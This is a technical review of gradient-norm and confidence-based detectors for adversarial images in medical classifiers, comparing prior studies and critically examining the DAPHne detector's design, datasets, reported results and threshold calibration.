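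Pixel gradients are also more practical than weight gradients for a laboratory that screens thousands of patches per slide. If no layer mixes information between patches, each patch's loss depends only on its own pixels, so software can sum the loss over a whole batch and still obtain each patch's pixel gradient. The patches all share the same weights, however, so the summed loss gives only one combined weight gradient. Measuring a weight gradient for each patch requires a separate backward pass per patch or software that keeps the contributions apart.

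### The choice of label

The loss can also be computed against labels other than the predicted one. In the worked example, using the true label would give gradient norms of 0.4 for the clean image, 12 for the attacked image near the boundary and almost 20 for the confidently wrong one. The gradient norm would then detect attacks very well, but computing it this way requires the true label, which is unknown when the classifier is needed.

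A uniform target, which assigns 1/K to each of K classes, needs no label. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit k becomes p_k − 1/K, which is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability and largest when it gives one class all the probability. This reverses the relation between gradient and confidence. The three example images would have gradient norms of 9.6, 2 and 10, so the image near the boundary would have an unusually small gradient, and the image misclassified with high confidence would be almost indistinguishable from the clean image by gradient norm.

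*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, a score built on the uniform target. The score is meant to detect out-of-distribution images, meaning ones unlike anything in the training data, and the paper did not test it on attacked images. The test used a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with added pictures of species, scenes and textures from outside those classes. GradNorm separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.793 for confidence.

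The predicted label worked much worse than the uniform target in this test. With the predicted label, familiar images had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones, as the formula above suggests, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Huang and colleagues compared the targets at the threshold where the score accepted 95% of familiar images. On one collection of scenes, the score accepted 48 percentage points more unfamiliar images with the predicted label than with the uniform target.

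A third option is a confounding label, which marks several classes as correct at once, or none. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a label with a 1 for every class. They paired it with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With the usual sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), the derivative with respect to logit k is

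(σ(z_k) − 1)/K

With the all-ones confounding label, the vector of derivatives depends on the absolute level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax confidence, 0.936, as logits of 14, 11 and 10, but the vector's length is about 0.19 in the first case and 0.00002 in the second. A confounding label can therefore add information about the outputs that softmax confidence lacks, even before the slope is taken into account.

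### Do such scores need a gradient at all?

Huang and colleagues tried gradients from different parts of the network, and the last layer did best, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.811 for all the weights together. They then showed that the last-layer score has a simple form. If h is the list of features that enters the last layer, and the norm is the sum of absolute values (L1), the score equals

(Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|)

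The gradient's size is the product of two factors, the size of the features and the distance of the output probabilities from uniform. Alone, these factors reached AUCs of 0.747 and 0.817, respectively. Their product scored higher, which Huang and colleagues took as evidence that the gradient combines useful information from both the features and the outputs.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, instead concluded from the same formula that computing a gradient is unnecessary, because both factors are available after the forward pass. They compared gradient scores with gradient-free ones on six pairings of digits, house numbers and small photographs. GradNorm's second factor alone averaged 0.935, compared with 0.906 for full GradNorm and 0.926 for the best gradient score. On ImageNet, feature size did help, but multiplying it by a simple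 function of the logits gave 0.879, again better than GradNorm's 0.864.

Igoe and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation that unfamiliar images have large gradients because the network would have to learn new features to handle them. If that were true, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than gradients from the last layer, which only combines existing features. They designed a score based on fitting the new image while still fitting one training image from each class. Its AUC was 0.925 with the last layer and only 0.787 with the whole network.

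Igoe and colleagues' argument applies fully to last-layer gradients. At the predicted label, the L1 norm of that gradient is exactly 2(1 − c) times the feature size, so it adds only feature size to a detector that already records confidence. The argument is weaker for pixel gradients, which pass through every layer and include the slope s(x), because the final features and probabilities alone don't determine that slope. Igoe and colleagues tested weight gradients on unfamiliar images, so their results leave open whether pixel gradients help with attacked ones. Their work still sets a sensible standard, which is to compare any proposed gradient score with the best score available from the forward pass.

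### Attacks that stop and attacks that continue

An early experiment on attacked images shows both sides of the worked example. Dhaliwal and Shintre (2018), in *Gradient Similarity*, trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on two classes of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. They applied several attacks to test images and compared the norm of the weight gradient before and after each attack. Two of the attacks were versions of BIM. BIM-A stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, and BIM-B ran for a fixed number of steps.

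| Attack | Digits: share with a larger gradient after the attack | Photographs: share with a larger gradient after the attack | Photographs: average size of the change (L2) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepFool | 99% | 100% | 1.03 |
| BIM-A | 98% | 93% | 1.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 88% | 2.01 |
| BIM-B | 64% | 2% | 4.42 |
| FGSM | 95% | 21% | 5.43 |

On the photographs, the gradient norm rose for 93% of images when BIM stopped at the boundary and for only 2% when it continued (BIM-B). Dhaliwal and Shintre attribute this to distance from the boundary. Near it, a small change to the weights can alter the prediction, so the loss is sensitive to them. BIM-B pushes images into regions where small changes have much less effect. With two classes, the factor 1 − c leads to the same expectation.

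The paper presents BIM-B as the only exception to the rise in gradient norm, but FGSM was another on the photographs, where it raised the norm for just 21% of images. FGSM's single step could not stop at the decision boundary, and the budget of 0.1 (about 25/255) was large enough to carry many images far beyond it. On an Android malware classifier, the norm rose in no more than half of cases under any attack. Whether attacked inputs have larger gradients therefore depends on the attack, the budget and the data.

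Dhaliwal and Shintre obtained these percentages by comparing each attacked image with its own original, which a detector never has, so they are not detection rates. A gradient norm can double and still lie within the normal range for clean images. Likewise, a fall in 98% of cases is useful to a detector only if the attacked values end up below those of most clean images. This network classified 98.7% of clean photographs correctly, so many clean images probably have tiny gradients too.

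The direction of the gradient was more consistent than its length. Dhaliwal and Shintre measured the angle between a test image's weight gradient and the gradients of training images. Clean images usually had at least one training image with a closely aligned gradient, while attacked images had weaker matches, even under BIM-B. A logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of its inputs, was trained on these similarities with examples of the attacks. It separated clean from attacked photographs with AUCs of at least 0.99. A simpler detector that combined the best match with the gradient's length did little better than chance on the photographs when the attacker knew about it.

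### How a trained detector can catch confident errors

Two years later, a detector called GraN (Lust and Condurache, 2020) performed very well on BIM-B, the kind of attack that had lowered the gradient norm. On a 12-layer network classifying all ten classes of CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.9974 for BIM-B but only 0.847 for BIM-A. It was 0.893 for ordinary mistakes on unattacked images.

GraN first uses the network to classify the original image. It then smooths the image slightly, runs the smoothed version through the same network, and computes the loss at the label predicted for the original. It backpropagates this loss to the weights and records the L1 norm of each layer's gradient. A logistic regression uses these norms to estimate the probability that the original prediction was wrong.

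Smoothing can greatly increase the small gradient of an attacked image that was classified with high confidence. Suppose the image has a confidence of 0.9999 in the wrong class, and smoothing removes enough of the perturbation to lower that class's probability to 0.3. The factor 1 − c then rises from 0.0001 to 0.7. With a slope of 20, the gradient norm rises from 0.002 to 14. A clean image should change much less, because its correct classification does not depend on a pattern of pixel changes that smoothing easily disrupts.

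However, Lust and Condurache used very light smoothing in GraN, a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the unit is the pixel, as is usual, each smoothed pixel keeps about 84% of its own value, and even a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next loses only about 30% of its strength. This probably wouldn't undo an attack that had gone well past the boundary. Lust and Condurache report that smoothing improved the results but was not essential.

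The training probably explains more than the smoothing does. Lust and Condurache trained a separate logistic regression for each attack, using successful examples of that attack and correctly classified clean images. A logistic regression can give a layer's norm a positive or a negative weight, so it can learn that unusually small gradients, rather than large ones, indicate BIM-B. The extreme values that BIM-B produces may then be easier to recognise than the moderate ones of BIM-A, which resemble those of clean images that are hard to classify. There were probably many such images, since the network classified only 87% of clean images correctly. Lust and Condurache give no results for GraN without smoothing, so the relative contributions of training and smoothing remain uncertain.

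This limits what GraN can show about a detector calibrated only on clean images. Without attacked examples, such a detector cannot learn that a small gradient can be suspicious or which layers to monitor, so its designer has to decide in advance which values should raise an alarm.

Lee and colleagues also trained their detector on attacked images. They recorded the squared norm of the gradient for each set of weights and fed these values to a small neural network. For a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.958 against PGD and 0.971 against the Carlini–Wagner attack. A fuller version of the work, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), tested the detector on attacks absent from its training data. After training on PGD alone, the detector reached an AUC of at least 0.91 on five other attacks but only 0.61 on a sixth, the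 semantic attack. A detector trained on one attack can work well against similar ones but may not reliably detect those that differ more.

The 2023 paper also compared label designs, and the differences were small. The all-ones label gave an AUC of 0.958 for PGD and 0.971 for Carlini–Wagner, while marking only the predicted class as correct gave 0.932 and 0.976. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found a large gap between the uniform target and the predicted label. Their score was a single number that had to be higher for one group than for the other, whereas the small network could learn any pattern across the layers. The choice of label therefore seems to matter more for a simple, untrained score, though the two studies also differed in their data and in the kind of image they tried to detect.

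### Alarms on one side or both

A detector can flag only large gradients and low confidence, or it can flag both extremes of each measure. Published AUCs for confidence show that this choice can strongly affect detection. An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one. Reversing the ranking changes an AUC of a to 1 − a.

In the 2023 tests by Lee and colleagues, the low-confidence alarm had an AUC of 0.876 against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they had set to accept any wrong label, however small its lead. Against AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, the same alarm scored 0.051. Attacked images were more confident than clean ones in about 95% of pairs, so an alarm on high confidence would have scored 0.949. PGD fell in between, at 0.572. A value close to 0.5 could mean that confidence carries no information,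 but it could also mean that some attacked images are less confident than clean ones and others more so. (The earlier paper gives 0.534 for Carlini–Wagner, with no change in the figure for the gradient method. The later value fits better with an attack that stops at the boundary.)

A two-sided alarm avoids having to guess which kind of attack will come, but each side is less sensitive than a one-sided alarm would be. If the laboratory accepts false alarms on 2% of clean patches, for example, it might allow 1% at each end. On the high-confidence side, a well-trained classifier already gives many clean patches a confidence very close to 1, so there may be little room for an attacked patch to score higher. A high AUC for the reversed signal therefore does not guarantee a good detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

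This problem remains whichever label is used. With the predicted label, a boundary attack produces a large gradient and a confident error produces a tiny one. With a uniform target, the boundary attack produces a small gradient and the confident error produces one slightly larger than normal. The predicted label is better for a two-sided alarm because, in the two-class example, the gradients of the clean image and the confident error differ by a factor of 200 with the predicted label but by only about 4% with the uniform target.

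### When a second signal adds information

Kalita and Singh (2026) addressed the general question in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, using consistency under small changes as the second signal instead of a gradient. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as rotating it by 2 degrees, blurring it or compressing it. They measured how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed, and combined the two into a consistency score.

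The signal is closely related to the pixel gradient. If a small change δ moves the image, the logits move by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian from the derivation above. The gradient norm measures sensitivity in the steepest direction, and the consistency score samples it in six directions that might occur in ordinary image processing. Kalita and Singh proved that a change can flip the label only if

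m ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where m is the winning logit's lead on the original image and Δ is the movement of the logits. The lead is already available from the forward pass. Consistency can therefore add information only through Δ.

They turned this into a condition for redundancy. Suppose that, among images with the same original logits, the logits of correctly and incorrectly classified images move in the same way when the image changes. Then no score that uses consistency can detect errors with a higher AUC than the best score based on the original logits alone. The second signal helps only if it differs between correctly and incorrectly classified images that have the same first signal.

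On clean images, the size of the movement added almost no information about errors beyond the logit lead. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by logit lead and checked whether the size of the movement separated correct from incorrect predictions within each group. The average AUC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. In one family of convolutional networks, the consistency score detected errors with an AUC 0.057 lower than that of confidence, despite needing 8 to 15 times as much computation.

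PGD changed the result. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kalita and Singh tested how well each score separated clean from attacked images:

| Perturbation budget | Low confidence | Consistency score | Movement of internal features |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.726 | 0.888 |

As the attack budget grew, the classifier became more confident on attacked images than on clean ones, so flagging low-confidence images became worse than guessing. The last column measures how far the features just before the final layer moved under the same six changes. This measure detected attacks better than the consistency score at every budget, perhaps because features can shift before the label or the confidence does.

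Kalita and Singh conclude that consistency adds information when an attack has made confidence misleading. The evidence for this is strongest at the smallest budget. A detector that flagged high confidence would have an AUC of 0.630 at 2/255, well below that of the consistency score, but 0.895 at 4/255 and 0.977 at 8/255, which is above it. At the larger budgets, confidence still distinguished attacked images from clean ones, but the attacked images tended to have higher confidence, not lower. A second signal should therefore be compared with a detector that flags both unusually high and unusually low confidence, because one that flags only low confidence is too easy to outperform.

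The experiments also show that combining two signals can be hard without examples of the problem. When image noise had inflated the classifier's confidence, adding consistency raised the AUC for detecting errors by 0.13 if Kalita and Singh fitted the combination to labelled images with the same noise, but by only 0.009 if they fitted it to clean images alone. These were errors on noisy images, not attacks, but the designer of a detector calibrated on clean images faces a similar problem and has to choose the combination by reasoning, as Babuc did for DAPHne's combined score, instead of learning it from attacked images. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could also evade it, but doing so at 4/255 reduced the share of attacks that changed the label from 98% to 6%.

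One of the four image collections was medical, a set of retinal scans. Confidence detected ordinary errors less well on these scans than on the other collections, with an AUC of 0.778, and consistency was even less accurate, at 0.693. The training images included few examples of some conditions. One network recognised only 12% of scans with drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers were as stable as its other answers. A classifier can therefore be stably wrong without an attack, so a normal detector reading is not evidence that the diagnosis is right.

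The check within groups of equal logit lead would also work for the pixel gradient. A developer could group clean and attacked patches into narrow confidence bands and measure how well the gradient norm separates them within each band. In a two-class problem, the factor 1 − c is nearly constant within a band, so any separation must come from the slope. The weight-gradient experiments of 2018 to 2023 did not isolate the slope in this way, and they used digits, house numbers, small photographs and malware, so they did not measure how well the slope separates clean from attacked tissue images.

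## Combining the signals: the DAPHne detector

DAPHne adds two quantities, the classifier's lack of confidence and the size of its pixel gradient, and flags an image when the total is unusually high. Babuc fixed the form of this sum in advance, whereas Lust and Condurache had fitted GraN's weights to attacked images. His paper appeared in September 2026 in the proceedings of TRUST-AI, a workshop on trustworthy AI. It leaves out some details needed to repeat the experiments, perhaps because the organisers suggested a limit of nine pages.

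### From image to alarm

The detector handles each image in five steps:

1. A forward pass gives the predicted label and the confidence c(x).
2. A backward pass gives the gradient norm at the predicted label.
3. A normalising step rescales the gradient norm so that it can sensibly be added to a probability. The result is ĝ(x).
4. A weighted sum gives the score: S(x) = α · ĝ(x) + (1 − α) · (1 − c(x)).
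5. If S(x) is above a threshold τ, the detector raises an alarm.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the gradient counts relative to the confidence. Babuc set τ at the 98th percentile of the clean validation images' scores, so about 2% of those images scored higher. New clean images should cause false alarms at about the same rate if they resemble the validation images. He calls the method "zero-shot" because neither training nor calibration involves attacked images.

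He also calls it model-agnostic, since it works with any classifier that supplies class probabilities and pixel gradients. This requirement excludes a commercial product that returns only a diagnosis and a probability, unless the manufacturer builds the detector in.

The three images from the earlier worked example show how the sum behaves. Suppose that normalising means dividing the gradient norm by 10, and that α is 0.5:

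| Image | Confidence | Gradient norm | Gradient term | Confidence term | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Attacked, just past the boundary | 0.60 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Attacked, well past the boundary | 0.9999 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 |

A threshold of 0.15 would flag the attacked image near the boundary and pass the clean one. It would also pass the confident error, whose score is 200 times lower than the clean image's. Any threshold low enough to flag the confident error would also flag the clean image.

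Adding the signals doesn't help here because the gradient norm already contains the factor 1 − c. If s(x) is the slope and k is the number that divides the gradient norm, the score becomes

S(x) = (1 − c(x)) · (α · s(x)/k + 1 − α)

DAPHne therefore flags an image when its confidence is below a cut-off that rises with the slope. With the threshold of 0.15, the cut-off is 0.75 for a slope of 2, 0.90 for a slope of 20, and 0.986 for a slope of 200. This adjustment is reasonable because an image in a steep region lies closer to the decision boundary than its confidence alone suggests. But as the confidence approaches 1, the score falls towards zero unless the slope grows just as fast.

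### The missing normalisation

Babuc gives no formula for step 3. His flow chart has a box marked "valid. norm.", which suggests that he rescaled the gradient norm using statistics from the clean validation images. The omission matters because the effect of α depends on k. For example, α = 0.5 with k = 10 ranks all images in the same order as α ≈ 0.91 with k = 100.

Reproducing the detector requires the same normalisation as well as the published α, because a different k can reverse the order of two images. Suppose the first image has a gradient norm of 4 and a confidence of 0.98, and the second has a gradient norm of 2 and a confidence of 0.80. With α at 0.5 and k at 10, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.20. With k at 20, the first scores 0.11 and the second 0.15.

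*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) shows how little space the missing information would take. Its detector for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, averages three scores. Before averaging, Wan and Yang subtract a reference value from each score and divide the result by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores on normal images. They note that the subtraction only shifts the total, which can be offset by adjusting the threshold, while the division can change how the images rank. Likewise, Babuc's choice of divisor affects which images DAPHne flags, but subtracting a mean would not.

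Gradient norms could also be normalised non-linearly, for instance by replacing each norm with its rank among the validation images. Any method that keeps the order of the norms still gives the smallest values to confident errors. A method that measured distance from the typical value in both directions would raise those values slightly. For example, if clean images had a median gradient norm of 0.4 and an interquartile range of 0.4, a norm of 8 would lie 19 interquartile ranges above the median, but a norm of zero would lie only one below it.

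### The alarm log

For every flagged image, DAPHne stores the image identifier, dataset, classifier architecture, predicted class, confidence, gradient norm, normalised score, threshold, attack type (if known), and time. Babuc calls this the semantic monitoring layer. It runs after the alarm decision, so it cannot affect the detection rate or the false positive rate.

Such a record can show why an alarm occurred. For the example image near the boundary, the log would contain a confidence of 0.60 and a score of 0.60. A reviewer who knows that α is 0.5 can work out that the confidence term contributed 0.20 and the gradient term 0.40. A run of alarms in a short period might indicate a fault or an attack at one stage of the imaging process. To trace it, a laboratory would also want to log the scanner, the patch's position on the slide and the version of the preparation software.

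A more basic limitation is that the log covers only flagged images. If a pathologist later finds that the detector passed an altered image, the log will have no entry for it. A laboratory that wants to study missed attacks or notice drift in the scores of clean images has to store the confidence and gradient norm of every image. This adds little work, since DAPHne has already computed both.

Babuc says he evaluated the log's completeness, its effect on running time and its usefulness for analysing failures, but he reports no measurements of them. He also gives no timings for the detector, which he calls lightweight because it uses one forward and one backward pass.

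### Cells and colonoscopy videos

Neither of Babuc's datasets contains tissue sections, although he describes both as histological. The larger, SIPaKMeD, comes from Pap smears, which are samples of loose cells from the cervix. In *SIPAKMED*, Plissiti, Dimitrakopoulos and colleagues describe cropping 4,049 single cells by hand from 966 photographs of cell clusters. Specialists sorted the cells into five types: two normal, two abnormal and one benign. The photographs came from a camera mounted on a microscope, not from a whole-slide scanner.

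The other dataset contains colonoscopy videos of 76 lesions, which Mesejo, Pizarro and colleagues (2016) collected for *Computer-Aided Classification of Gastrointestinal Lesions in Regular Colonoscopy*. Doctors had filmed the lesions under white light and under narrow-band light, which makes blood vessels stand out. Histology supplied the correct diagnosis for each lesion, but the dataset doesn't include the microscope images. The version in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, *Gastrointestinal Lesions in Regular Colonoscopy* (2016), has only 698 numerical features per recording and no images. An attack on pixels needs video frames, so Babuc presumably worked from the original videos.

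DAPHne's published results therefore don't directly show how well it works on patches from whole-slide images. A single cell on a plain background looks different from a patch of tissue packed with nuclei and fibres, and the normal range of gradient norms may differ too. To use DAPHne on tissue, a developer would have to recalibrate the threshold and repeat the attack tests.

Babuc used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and kept the class proportions equal. For SIPaKMeD, this leaves about 607 cells each for validation and testing. Each source photograph supplied about four cells on average, and Babuc does not mention keeping cells from the same photograph in the same set. Neighbouring cells share staining, focus and lighting. If some fell into the validation set and others into the test set, the clean test images would resemble the calibration images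 more closely than images from another laboratory would. That would make a false positive rate near 2% easier to achieve.

Fifteen percent of the bowel lesions is about 11 lesions. With one image per lesion, the 98th percentile of the 11 scores is close to the highest score, so one unusual lesion could practically determine the threshold. Using several frames per lesion would not increase the number of independent scores. Babuc reports no separate results for this dataset.

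### Classifiers and attacks

The experiments covered four classifiers. Two came from Babuc's earlier work. One was from *AD-ZeroNAS* (Babuc and Fortis, 2025), which presented a way to search for efficient network designs. The other was from *Bionnica*, in which Babuc, Ivaşcu and colleagues built a small convolutional network to classify polyps as benign or premalignant in colonoscopy images rather than microscope images. The remaining two, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, are standard convolutional networks. Babuc trained all four on clean images only, for up to 50 passes through the data.

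Babuc generated FGSM images at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 but gives separate results only for 2/255. For PGD he used budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, with ten steps of 1/255 each. The generator-based attack had no size limit, and he gives neither the typical size of its perturbations nor any examples, so it is unclear whether a pathologist would have noticed them. This matters because a detector is less useful if it catches only visible changes.

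### Detection rates

Babuc set every detector's threshold from clean validation images, aiming for a false positive rate of about 2%. The table gives the detection rate, with the AUC in brackets:

| Attack | DAPHne | LID | Feature squeezing | Monte Carlo dropout | Low confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 84.6% (0.90) | 76.8% (0.92) | 82.5% (0.91) | 70.4% (0.79) | 62.1% (0.73) |
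| PGD, 4/255 | 89.8% (0.93) | 82.3% (0.87) | 81.6% (0.84) | 75.9% (0.83) | 68.4% (0.77) |
| PGD, 8/255 | 92.3% (0.95) | 84.9% (0.89) | 83.2% (0.86) | 78.1% (0.85) | 71.0% (0.79) |

DAPHne had the highest detection rate against all three attacks, but LID and feature squeezing had higher AUCs on FGSM. This is possible because the AUC covers every threshold. The detection rate at 2% false positives is more relevant, but DAPHne's lead over feature squeezing on FGSM is only 2.1 percentage points, or about 13 images in a test set of 607 cells. Babuc gives no error bars or results from repeated training runs, so this lead could be due to chance. DAPHne's 7.4-point lead over LID on the stronger PGD attack is more convincing.

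Against the generator-based attack, DAPHne detected 81.6% of images with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 54.2% for Monte Carlo dropout and 41.8% for low confidence. The gap looks large partly because this comparison omits LID and feature squeezing, the two strongest competitors on the other attacks. The same table has a "Confidence prediction" column, which Babuc does not define, with values from 0.90 to 0.95 that differ between detectors. These values cannot simply be the classifier's average confidence on the attacked images, since that would be the same for every detector.

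### Which attacked images count

Babuc does not report the classifiers' accuracy on clean images or how often each attack changed the predicted label. His threat model includes attackers who only want to lower the classifier's confidence. An image that the classifier still labels correctly, but with less confidence, may therefore count as attacked, and a detector that uses low confidence as a signal will tend to catch it.

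Detectors with the same overall detection rate can differ a lot in how many mislabeled images they catch. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack altered 600 images and changed the classifier's label for 300 of them. At the published detection rate of 84.6%, the detector would flag 508 altered images and miss 92. If all 92 misses were among the 300 mislabeled images, it would have caught only 208 of those, or 69%. If none were, it would have caught all 300.

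Wan and Yang avoid this ambiguity. They count an attacked image only if CLIP labelled the original correctly and the altered version incorrectly, and they use the same attacked images for every detector. Their detector caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal test images. The strongest competing method caught 95.56% and raised 89 false alarms on the same normal images. These rates are not a benchmark for DAPHne, because Wan and Yang's detector learned from PGD images and worked on everyday photographs, but their way of counting would apply directly.

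### Taking the score apart

An ablation study removes parts of a method to find out how much each contributes. Babuc tested each signal alone and three values of α:

| Score | AUC, gradient-based attacks | AUC, generator-based attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confidence alone | 0.78 | 0.62 | 55.9% | 2.0% |
| Gradient alone | 0.86 | 0.80 | 73.4% | 2.2% |
| Both, α = 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 83.2% | 2.0% |
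| Both, α = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 84.7% | 2.0% |
| Both, α = 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 86.1% | 2.0% |

Combining the signals with equal weights gave a detection rate 11.3 percentage points higher than the gradient alone and 28.8 points higher than confidence alone. The choice of α made much less difference, which helps a designer who has no attacked images to tune it with, although the range that works will shift with the unknown normalisation. Raising α to 0.7 improved the overall detection rate but slightly lowered the AUC on the generator-based attack. Choosing 0.7 because of this table would mean tuning the detector on attacked images, so it would no longer be zero-shot. Babuc does not state which α produced his main results, but 0.5 matches the AUC of 0.88 that he reports for the generator-based attack.

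The gain is surprisingly large for two signals that share the factor 1 − c. On gradient-based attacks, the gradient alone ranked the attacked image as more suspicious in 86% of pairs of one attacked and one clean image, and confidence alone did so in 78%. Both must have been correct in at least 64% of pairs, since 0.86 + 0.78 − 1 = 0.64. When both signals rank the same image as more suspicious, their sum does too, so it can improve on them only in pairs where they disagree. To reach 93%, the sum must rank at least four in five of those pairs correctly. The figures for the generator-based attack give almost the same proportion.

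If all images had the same slope, the gradient norm would be a multiple of 1 − c and the signals would never disagree. The ablation therefore implies that the slope carries a good deal of information about attacks on these images. That would be an important finding, which the earlier experiments with weight gradients could not provide. However, Kalita and Singh gained almost nothing when they fitted a combination of signals on clean images alone, though their task was to find errors on noisy images. Comparing gradient norms within narrow confidence bands would show whether the slope separates clean from attacked images in Babuc's data.

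### Results that do not fit together

To test whether DAPHne works on different networks, Babuc applied a mixture of FGSM, PGD and generator-based attacks to SIPaKMeD:

| | AD-ZeroNAS | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | Bionnica |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection rate | 81.6% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 77.5% |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Both figures for AD-ZeroNAS are identical to DAPHne's figures against the generator-based attack alone. The detection rate for a mixture of attacks is a weighted average of the rates for each attack, and so is the AUC when the clean images are the same. If DAPHne detects 81.6% of generated images and at least 84.6% of the others, its rate on the mixture must exceed 81.6%. The unreported FGSM images at 4/255 and 8/255 could have lowered the average, but both figures would have had to match the generator-only values exactly, so a copying or labelling error seems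 more likely.

The other three classifiers' rates on the mixture are all lower than any rate Babuc reports for DAPHne against a single attack, and lower than the 84.7% in the ablation. He does not state which classifier or dataset produced those higher figures. They may come from the most favourable combination, or the colonoscopy images may have raised them.

The comparison partly supports the claim that DAPHne is model-agnostic. Detection varied by only about four percentage points across four networks, two of which Babuc did not help design. For a new classifier, a detection rate just below 80% is a more cautious estimate than the 92.3% for the strongest PGD attack. That estimate still applies only to Pap smear cells and to attackers who ignore the detector.

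### Why detection rises with the strength of the attack

DAPHne detected more PGD images at 8/255 than at 4/255, even though its score falls towards zero for the confident errors that PGD tends to produce at large budgets. Dhaliwal and Shintre's BIM-B attack, which lowered the gradient norm of nearly all their photographs, also ran for ten steps. But their budget of about 25/255 was roughly three times Babuc's largest, and they measured weight gradients.

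The results for low confidence alone make the conflict clearer, because they involve neither a gradient nor a normalisation. In Babuc's tests with PGD at 8/255, low confidence detected attacks with an AUC of 0.79, whereas Kalita and Singh found 0.023 at the same budget on small photographs. The attacked images themselves must have been very different in the two studies.

The simplest explanation is that Babuc's attacks left most images fairly close to the decision boundary. The two-class example shows what would follow. Suppose an attack gradually reduces the lead of the correct class while the slope stays at 20, and the alarm threshold is 0.15:

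| Lead of the correct class | Predicted label | Confidence | Score | Alarm |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 3.89 (no attack) | Correct | 0.98 | 0.03 | No |
| 1.50 | Correct | 0.82 | 0.27 | Yes |
| −0.41 | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| −1.50 | Wrong | 0.82 | 0.27 | Yes |
| −4.00 | Wrong | 0.98 | 0.03 | No |
| −9.21 | Wrong | 0.9999 | 0.00015 | No |

As the attack gets stronger, the score first rises and then falls. If a budget of 8/255 brought most images only to the middle rows, detection would still be rising, and larger budgets or more steps would eventually reduce it. This is possible with Babuc's settings, because a pixel value reaches the 8/255 limit only if at least eight of the ten steps of 1/255 move it in the same direction. Some of the flagged images might then still have had the correct label, as in the second row.

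A gradient alarm can do very well on images near the boundary. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) set a threshold on the gradient of the network's output and flagged 96% of PGD images and 6% of clean ones on CIFAR-10, but the attacks stopped altering each image once its label changed. Babuc does not mention stopping his attacks early. Networks with ordinary training also tend to be very vulnerable at 8/255, as the brain tumour experiments showed, so it would be somewhat surprising if ten steps had left most images near the boundary.

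An error in the code could have a similar effect on the gradient term. If the detector's loss had used the test images' true labels, as FGSM and PGD do, confident errors would have had very large gradients, and detection would have risen with the budget. Babuc states that he used the predicted label, and nothing in the paper contradicts this. Such an error would also not explain the low-confidence results, since computing confidence requires no label. Unusually steep slopes in the attacked images are not a full explanation either, because they also leave the low-confidence results unexplained.

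Babuc could settle the question by publishing the distributions of the confidence, the unnormalised gradient norm and the score for clean images and for each attack and budget. The attacked images would need to be split by whether their label changed. If the attacks stopped near the boundary, successful PGD images should mostly have lower confidence and larger gradients than clean ones. If their confidence clusters near 1, the score as written could flag 92.3% of them only if their slopes were thousands of times steeper than those of clean images, or if the normalisation did something unusual.

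DAPHne could also be tested against longer attacks. Wan and Yang ran PGD for 40 and 100 steps, while Babuc ran it for ten. If DAPHne's detection rate fell as the number of steps grew, an attacker could evade it by running a standard attack for longer, even without knowing the detector exists. Babuc leaves attackers who know about the detector to future work.

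## Setting the threshold and handling false alarms

Babuc chose his threshold so that 2% of clean images would cause an alarm. A laboratory that follows the same procedure can get a false alarm rate well above or below 2%, because a small sample of clean images gives only a rough estimate of the right threshold and later images may differ from that sample. Even at a 2% rate, nearly all alarms will be false if attacks are rare.

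### Calibrating on clean images

Clean calibration takes four steps:

1. Collect clean images that the classifier did not train on, from the same scanner, stain and tissue type that the detector will monitor.
2. Compute each image's score with the software that will run in daily use.
3. Choose a target false positive rate and place the threshold so that this share of the scores lies above it.
4. Count the alarms on a second set of clean images, from other patients.

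Step 3 depends on very few images. With 607 validation images, about as many as Babuc had for Pap smear cells, the 98th percentile is determined by the 12 highest scores. Another 607 images would give a different threshold. If the threshold equals the k-th highest of n independent clean scores, the true false positive rate follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. For k = 12 and n = 607, its mean is 2.0%, and 95% of the distribution lies between about 1.0% and 3.2%, so two laboratories could follow the same steps and have false positive rates that differ threefold.

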